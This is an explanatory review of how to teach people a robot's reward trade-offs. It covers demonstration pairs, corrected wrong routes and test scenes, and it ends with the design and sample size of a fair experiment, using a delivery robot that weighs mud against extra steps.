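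Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may have been too few for a gradual introduction to matter. A robot with ten features might give a different result. The study did not test whether scenes should match, because the program chose each scene to look like the previous one in all four groups.

The poor scores in easy scenes also suggested that the lesson moved on before people understood its first points. In a 2024 experiment with 206 people, Lee and colleagues found that adapting the teaching to people's test answers reduced the reward lost through their mistakes by 43%, compared with a fixed series of demonstrations.

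### Correcting a robot's wrong path

Mathematics teachers sometimes show students a wrong solution and ask them to find the mistake. McLaren and colleagues studied students aged about 12 who were learning decimals, and found that those who explained and corrected errors did better on a later test. Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), applied the idea to robots.

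The experiment had 39 participants, who learned about the delivery robot and a second robot that could pick up a skateboard to travel more easily. All saw the same demonstrations and practice scenes. In the practice scenes, 14 people entered the route they expected the robot to take, and another 13 did the same and explained their choice in writing. The remaining 12 saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then entered and explained the correct one.

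The wrong routes came from mistakes that people in Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment had often made. In one, the robot cuts through mud to reach the package, although the real robot would go around it. Someone who expects this route apparently thinks that crossing a patch of mud is less bad than taking two extra steps. The wrong and correct routes therefore form a chosen-and-rejected pair aimed at that mistake about the trade-off.

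Correcting such routes had no detectable benefit. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct predictions immediately after the lesson (p = 0.53) or when 30 of the participants returned 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87). They also did not differ in how much reward their wrong routes would have lost. The people who corrected wrong routes did not report better understanding or higher mental load than the others.

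Narayan nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting routes improves memory. Between the two tests, the average number of correct predictions rose in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that didn't. But the groups did not differ significantly in this change (p = 0.59) or in the change in lost reward (p = 0.23). With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, a few people having a good or bad day could produce this pattern. Five of the 13 people who had only explained their own routes did not return for the second test, so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

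The groups were probably too small to detect a realistic benefit, as Narayan acknowledges. They also differed less than they seem to, because people in every group who entered a wrong route in a practice scene then saw it next to the robot's actual route. People who never received a prepared wrong route therefore still saw wrong routes whenever they made a mistake, and those routes matched their own misunderstandings. Some people in the other groups wrote very brief or nonsensical explanations, which suggests that they put little effort into finding the error.

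### Highlighted text and corrections by hand

Two experiments on people teaching machines are relevant to parts of the method. In a study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2025), 18 participants each tried three versions of a text-labelling tool. The first showed altered texts that did not follow variation theory. The second showed texts that were similar to one the person had already labelled but probably needed a different label. The third did the same and highlighted the words that had changed.

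Only highlighting brought a clear benefit. People labelled a batch of examples significantly faster with it than with either of the other versions. They also rated it as more useful and felt they had learned more about the texts. Closely matched examples without highlighting did no better than ordinary ones on any of these measures, and participants had trouble finding the differences between the matched examples.

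For a robot designer, this suggests that a viewer may not notice the one detail that changes in a minimal pair. It supports the 2021 researchers' proposal to add a border to the extra patch of mud. It doesn't show that matching is unnecessary, because no version highlighted the changes in ordinary examples, and highlighting only makes sense when two examples are mostly the same. The study also relied on participants' own judgement of what they had learned, and they were learning about texts and a labelling program.

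The other experiment tests Bajcsy and colleagues' idea that a robot corrected by hand should update one feature at a time. CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) that this is because people's corrections don't isolate exactly what they want to change. A push meant to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup.

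*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports a test of this approach with 12 people. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. After each push, the robot updated either all its weights or only one.

When both weights were wrong, the robot's final estimate was closer to the intended weights if it updated one at a time. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time was better at keeping the weight for the cup's angle unchanged but worse at correcting the height weight. In both tasks, this method led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. It did not reduce the time people spent pushing or the force they used.

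A robot that learns better isn't necessarily easier for people to predict. In another experiment in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, ten participants thought that a robot that learned from their pushes understood them much better than one that didn't learn, but they found it no easier to predict. One said that a hard enough push seemed to put the robot into a different mode.

### Inferring a rule or remembering a route

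All the methods for choosing informative demonstrations assume that viewers infer the robot's weights from its route. A viewer could instead memorize the routes and copy the closest one in a new scene. This viewer learns little from the two-situation pair. They may remember that the robot went round the mud once and drove through it once, without connecting either route with the length of the wall.

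Participants' comments in the 2021 experiments give some evidence of how they approached the games. One thought that each yellow square might take away two points, which is an attempt to infer a weight. Another wrote that yellow tiles "should be avoided, but not always" and did not understand the rule. A third described memorizing patterns and matching the best moves to them. Two people classified the comments independently and agreed on 79% of them. Comments that described inferring a reward outnumbered those that described copying or were unclear. But commenting was optional, and the researchers had told all participants that a score came from weighted features, which may have encouraged them to infer rewards.

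Participants in Narayan's two explanation groups were required to write explanations, and they produced 363. They most often referred to the costs and rewards of features. One person, for example, decided against a detour to a recharging station because it made the journey too long to be worthwhile. Fifteen of the 25 people mainly gave explanations of this kind, while only two mostly referred back to earlier demonstrations. The 15 also tended to predict the robot's routes better than the rest. Reasoning about rewards may have helped them, or people who found the task easy may have been more inclined to reason that way.

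The number of demonstrations may also affect how people reason. In the 2021 comments, participants showed signs of inferring a reward much more often in the experiment with five demonstrations per game than in the one with two or three. The experiments differed in other ways, so the number of demonstrations may not be the cause. If it is, a viewer who sees only one pair will be more likely to memorize two routes than to work out the trade-off that explains them.

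## Testing what viewers learned and detecting misleading pairs

A viewer who has memorized two routes can pass the same test as one who has worked out the trade-off. Suppose both have seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid one patch of mud, but drive through the patch when avoiding it would take four. In a new scene with one patch and a detour that adds ten steps, both correctly predict that the robot will drive through. One knows roughly how many extra steps the robot will take to avoid a patch, while the other remembers that the robot went straight on when the wall was long. A test has to include scenes where these two viewers would give different answers.

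### Scenes that separate the viewers

To find such scenes, the designer can list the rules that viewers might have learned and look for places where the rules disagree. After the one-patch pair, three scenes are enough to separate four rules:

| New scene | Knows the trade-off | "Mud is bad" | "It likes short routes" | Copies the scene with the most similar wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 patches on the straight route, dry way round adds 4 steps | round | round | straight | straight |
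| 2 patches on the straight route, dry way round adds 10 steps | straight | round | straight | straight |
| 1 patch on each route, way round adds 2 steps | straight | straight | straight | round |

The viewer who knows the trade-off is right every time, and each of the others makes a different set of mistakes. Someone who guesses between the two routes has a one in eight chance of getting all three scenes right, or one in 64 with two versions of each scene.

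The test scenes shouldn't require more precision than the demonstrations provide. The one-patch pair shows only that a patch is worth between two and four steps, so a viewer who has seen only that pair can't predict what the robot will do with four patches and a ten-step detour. A viewer who has also seen the three-patch pair knows that a patch is worth between 2.67 and 3.33 steps, and can predict that the robot will accept ten extra steps to avoid four patches but refuse 14. These two scenes lie on either side of the switch point, so a wrong prediction also shows whether the viewer overestimates or underestimates what a patch is worth. Someone who thinks it is worth four steps will predict a detour in both scenes, and someone who thinks it is worth two will predict that the robot drives through the patches in both.

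A scene's difficulty depends on what the viewer already believes. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues estimated difficulty from the share of a viewer's plausible beliefs that would lead to the right answer. For example, if a viewer considers every trade-off from 2 to 10 steps per patch equally likely, three-quarters of those values lead to the correct prediction that the robot will refuse an eight-step detour around one patch. Only a quarter lead to the correct prediction that it will refuse a four-step detour. Participants found the best route in 86% of the scenes classed as easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

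### Asking for the limit

The designer can also ask, "What is the longest detour the robot would take to avoid one patch of mud?" and then repeat the question for three patches. A viewer who knows the trade-off might answer three steps and nine. Two and eight are also right, because detours on this grid always add an even number of steps. Someone who answers three both times has learned a fixed limit on detours instead of a rate per patch, and someone who answers "as long as it takes" has learned only that mud is bad. The designer should ask these questions after the route predictions, because the wording reveals that the robot has a limit.

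Sanneman and Shah propose four tests of whether people understand a robot's reward function. People describe how the robot decides, pick the reward function's features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, choose the best of several paths, and draw the best path themselves. The irrelevant features help identify viewers who attribute the robot's behavior to the wrong detail.

Two of their scoring formulas, those for the description and the list, need care because they don't measure whether a viewer learned how much worse one feature is than another. Each formula divides the number of features and rankings that the viewer's answer shares with the robot's reward function by the number that appear in either. A viewer who names mud and steps and ranks mud as worse gets full marks, even if they wrongly think one patch of mud is as bad as ten steps.

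For a drawn path, the formula is

1 − (best score − viewer's score) / best score

Dividing the viewer's score by the best score fails when all the scores are negative. If the best route scores −8 and the viewer's scores −9, the result is 1.125, which is better than the 1 that a perfect answer would get. It is simpler to report the points lost, as Narayan did, alongside the number of correct routes. Points lost give little weight to mistakes near the switch point, where routes have similar scores, but those are the mistakes that show how precisely a viewer knows the trade-off.

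The designer should test viewers again after at least a day, using new scenes of similar difficulty, and give no feedback in between. Narayan found no standard delay in the research on classroom learning, and points out that a surgeon needs to remember a medical robot's behaviour for longer than a pedestrian needs to remember a delivery robot's. The scenes should also leave room for scores to rise or fall. Narayan suspected that people had done too well with the delivery robot, and too badly with the skateboard robot, for a second test to show much change.

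### How pairs mislead

A viewer may attribute the robot's choice to the wrong difference between the situations. In the two-situation pair, the longer wall matters only because it lengthens the detour, but a viewer could conclude that the robot always drives straight on beside a long wall. To check for this mistake, the designer can show a long wall with a gap that shortens the detour to two steps. The robot goes round, but a viewer who has made the mistake will expect it to go straight. A second pair, in which a parked truck rather than a wall lengthens the detour, should correct the mistake.

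A pair can also mislead viewers when the designer's list omits a feature that the robot takes into account. Suppose the robot also keeps away from people, and a worker was standing beside the mud in the original scene. Viewers would attribute the whole detour to the mud and overestimate its penalty. Their predictions would then match one another's and the designer's calculations, but the robot would behave differently, mostly in scenes with people. The designer can look for such errors beforehand by comparing the robot's routes in many varied scenes with the routes that the listed weights predict.

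Safety filters can make a missing feature harder to find, because they stop the robot from showing unacceptable behaviour. *Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated paths for this reason, and warns that reward models fitted to filtered behaviour give too high a score to behaviour people would reject. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that names the feature it is unsure about before it asks people for demonstrations. A designer could similarly ask experienced operators what else seems to affect the robot's route.

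If the designer shows only borderline cases, the robot can seem indecisive. For example, it accepts eight extra steps to avoid three patches of mud but refuses ten, and the two scenes look almost the same. Viewers who think the robot is choosing at random will answer inconsistently even in clear cases, such as a 20-step detour around one patch, whereas viewers who learned the wrong trade-off will make errors in one direction. The designer can make the robot seem less random by adding clear cases from the same site, with detours of two and 20 steps. Viewers then see the robot change its choice once across detours of 2, 8, 10 and 20 extra steps.

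After watching a chosen-and-rejected pair, people may remember the rejected path as the one the robot chose. These viewers answer correctly right after the lesson but pick the rejected path a day later, so the delayed test should include the original scene. If viewers have forgotten which path the robot chose, about half will pick each one, but if they have confused the two, most will pick the rejected path. To prevent this confusion, the designer can end the lesson by replaying only the chosen path, or use a two-situation pair, in which the robot chooses both paths, one in each situation.

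### When one trade-off does not fit every scene

Even a viewer who has learned a pair perfectly will make mistakes if the trade-off changes from one situation to another. Suppose a patch of mud is as bad as three steps when the robot carries a light load, but as bad as six when it carries a heavy one. With one patch on the straight route, the robot behaves like this:

| Load | Way round adds 2 steps | Way round adds 4 steps | Way round adds 8 steps |
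|---|---|---|---|
| Light | round | straight | straight |
| Heavy | round | round | straight |

The original pair, shown with a light load, gives limits of two and four steps. A viewer who applies these limits to a heavy load will be right about detours of two and eight steps but wrong about four. A test without the heavy-load scene with a four-step detour would not reveal this error. The light-load and heavy-load scenes with a four-step detour also make a good minimal pair, because only the load differs and the robot changes its route.

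The designer can treat "mud crossed with a heavy load" as a separate feature, which makes the reward a weighted sum again. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that features can be as complex as necessary, so using a weighted sum doesn't really limit which rewards the designer can express. However, the same paper cites an estimate that people can reason about only around four variables at once, so viewers would struggle if the penalty also depended on slope, rain and the time of day.

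The designer can detect a changing trade-off by comparing the limits from different scenes. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for the first patch of mud but only 1 for each later patch, because it is already dirty. It then loses 7 points for crossing five patches, so it will take six extra steps to avoid them but not eight. Those choices would put the trade-off between 1.2 and 1.6 steps per patch, while the one-patch pair puts it between two and four. These ranges don't overlap, so no single trade-off fits both scenes.

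### Rewards learned by a neural network

A neural network that learns a reward function from people's preferences can score every path without having a separate weight for mud. The designer can still measure the trade-off in one scene by adding one step to a route, then one patch of mud, and comparing the drops in score. If the extra step lowers the score by 0.2 and the extra patch lowers it by 0.7, a patch lowers it as much as 3.5 steps would in that scene. The ratio could be 1.5 at another site, so the designer has to repeat the measurement in many scenes.

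Research on language models shows why the designer should test an explanation before using it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to suggest which behaviour made a reward model score one answer above another, then tested each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the suggestions changed both scores in the expected direction, depending on the models. The designer can test an explanation of a robot's choice in the same way, by adding mud to a dry route and removing it from a muddy one.

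Some robots have only a learned policy, with no reward function that the designer can inspect. A two-situation pair still works, because the designer can lengthen the wall until the robot changes its route. Trying every length within the range of interest is safest, since a robot controlled by a neural network might take a detour of two extra steps, not take one of four, and take one of six. There may also be no length at which the robot changes its route. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) acknowledges a similar problem with text, where there is no guarantee of finding an altered answer that reverses a model's preference.

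To find scenes worth showing, the designer could use the method in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which alters a policy's starting situation to bring out unusual behaviour. The method selects for variety, so the designer would still have to build a matching partner for each scene. *BXRL* (2026) proposes summarizing a behaviour as a single number, averaged over a fixed set of observations. For the delivery robot, this number could be the probability of taking a four-step detour around one patch, averaged over 50 sites.

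The chosen-and-rejected pair loses more when the robot has no mud weight, because the designer can't reduce that weight to produce the rejected path. Some methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) let the user propose a different action and then compare the resulting sequence with the agent's. The viewer could draw the path they expected, and the designer could show it beside the robot's. The caption can say that the robot doesn't take the viewer's path, but it can't say that the robot would take it if it avoided mud less strongly.

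Without explicit weights, the designer can therefore only describe how the robot behaves in similar scenes: "On sites like these, the robot will take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, but not four." The designer can't promise that avoiding a patch is worth three extra steps everywhere.

Some evidence suggests that people can judge trained policies by comparing their behaviour. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a different trained policy. Most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. One group saw both policies on the board where they had just corrected the agent, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

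When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The statistical tests seem to count each judgement separately instead of giving each person one score, so they probably overstate the certainty of the result. Participants also knew how many points each event earned, so they had to judge which policy was better but didn't have to infer the policies' priorities. Still, the result suggests that a familiar scene is a poor choice if it hides the difference between two policies. The groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so satisfaction ratings can't replace a test of understanding.

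This research comes from games and other simple simulations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Robots that only roughly follow their reward

A robot may not always take the best route, even when its weights are known. Under the earlier rule for imperfect agents, the delivery robot takes the better route about 73% of the time in each scene of the one-patch pair. If the designer records each scene once, the chance that both videos show the better route is only about 53%. The designer should run each scene many times, show the usual route and say how often the robot takes it.

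The path the robot takes should also score higher than the one it rejects. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated swinging arm. One method of selecting examples chose a path that was shorter than every alternative, so the comparison made sense. An older method chose a path that some alternatives beat, which made the agent's choice hard to explain.

Clearer scenes are much more likely to produce representative videos. With three patches of mud, the better route scores five points higher whether the detour adds four steps or 14, so the robot takes it more than 99% of the time in both scenes. The limits are wider, though, at 1.33 and 4.67 steps per patch. The designer should also change the test, asking "Out of ten runs, how many times would the robot go round?" instead of asking for one route.

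### A fair experiment

To find out whether minimal pairs help, an experiment has to change how the demonstrations are grouped and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to show everyone the same videos. Four sites that look different could have one, two, three and four patches of mud. Each would supply one video of the robot going round and one of it driving through, with only the length of the detour changed. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three groups:

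| Group | How the eight videos appear |
|---|---|
| Single-difference pairs | Side by side, with both videos from the same site |
| Multi-difference pairs | Side by side, with a detour from one site and a drive through mud from another |
| Unpaired demonstrations | One at a time, with videos from the same site never in succession |

Comparing the single-difference and multi-difference groups tests whether matching the scenes helps. Comparing the multi-difference and unpaired groups tests whether seeing two demonstrations together helps. A viewer who drew every possible conclusion would learn the same limits in all three groups.

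Using the same videos also avoids the unequal exposure to correct and wrong movements in the study by Horter and colleagues. Here every video would show the refused route as a faint line, so all groups would see the same wrong options. The test would use new scenes with new wrong routes.

Viewing time also has to match across the groups. In the paired groups, the second video can play after the first while the first stays on the screen, and every video can play twice in all three groups. After each video, everyone would answer the same question, "Why did the robot take this route?" Captions that state the trade-off should appear only after the final test, because they would give every group the answer.

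The test could have 12 new scenes, six on each side of the switch point, followed by the questions about the longest detour. Half of each group would take version A immediately and version B a day later, and the other half would take B first. Before collecting data, the researchers should choose a main comparison, such as the difference between the single-difference and multi-difference groups in correct routes on the immediate test, with one score per person.

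### How many people it needs

Horter and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the necessary size. They found a difference of 17.8 percentage points with a t-value of 1.43, from groups of 19 and 21. Dividing the difference by the t-value gives its standard error, which in turn gives the standard deviation of people's scores:

standard error = 17.8 / 1.43 ≈ 12.4 points

standard deviation = 12.4 / √(1/19 + 1/21) ≈ 39 points

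For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17.8 points, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the calculation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (39.3 / 17.8)² ≈ 77

At 77 people per group, three groups require 231 people. About 23% of Narayan's participants didn't return for the delayed test, so a study should start with about 100 people per group to have 77 a day later. Narayan suggests 20 to 40 per group for future studies of wrong examples, but even a study with 40 per group would detect a difference of this size only about half the time.

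The estimate could easily be too low. Horter and colleagues compared contrast with no contrast, while this experiment mainly compares two kinds of contrast, which may differ less. If the true difference were half as large as assumed, the experiment would need about 306 people per group. With 77 per group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the observed difference, so a result near zero would rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.
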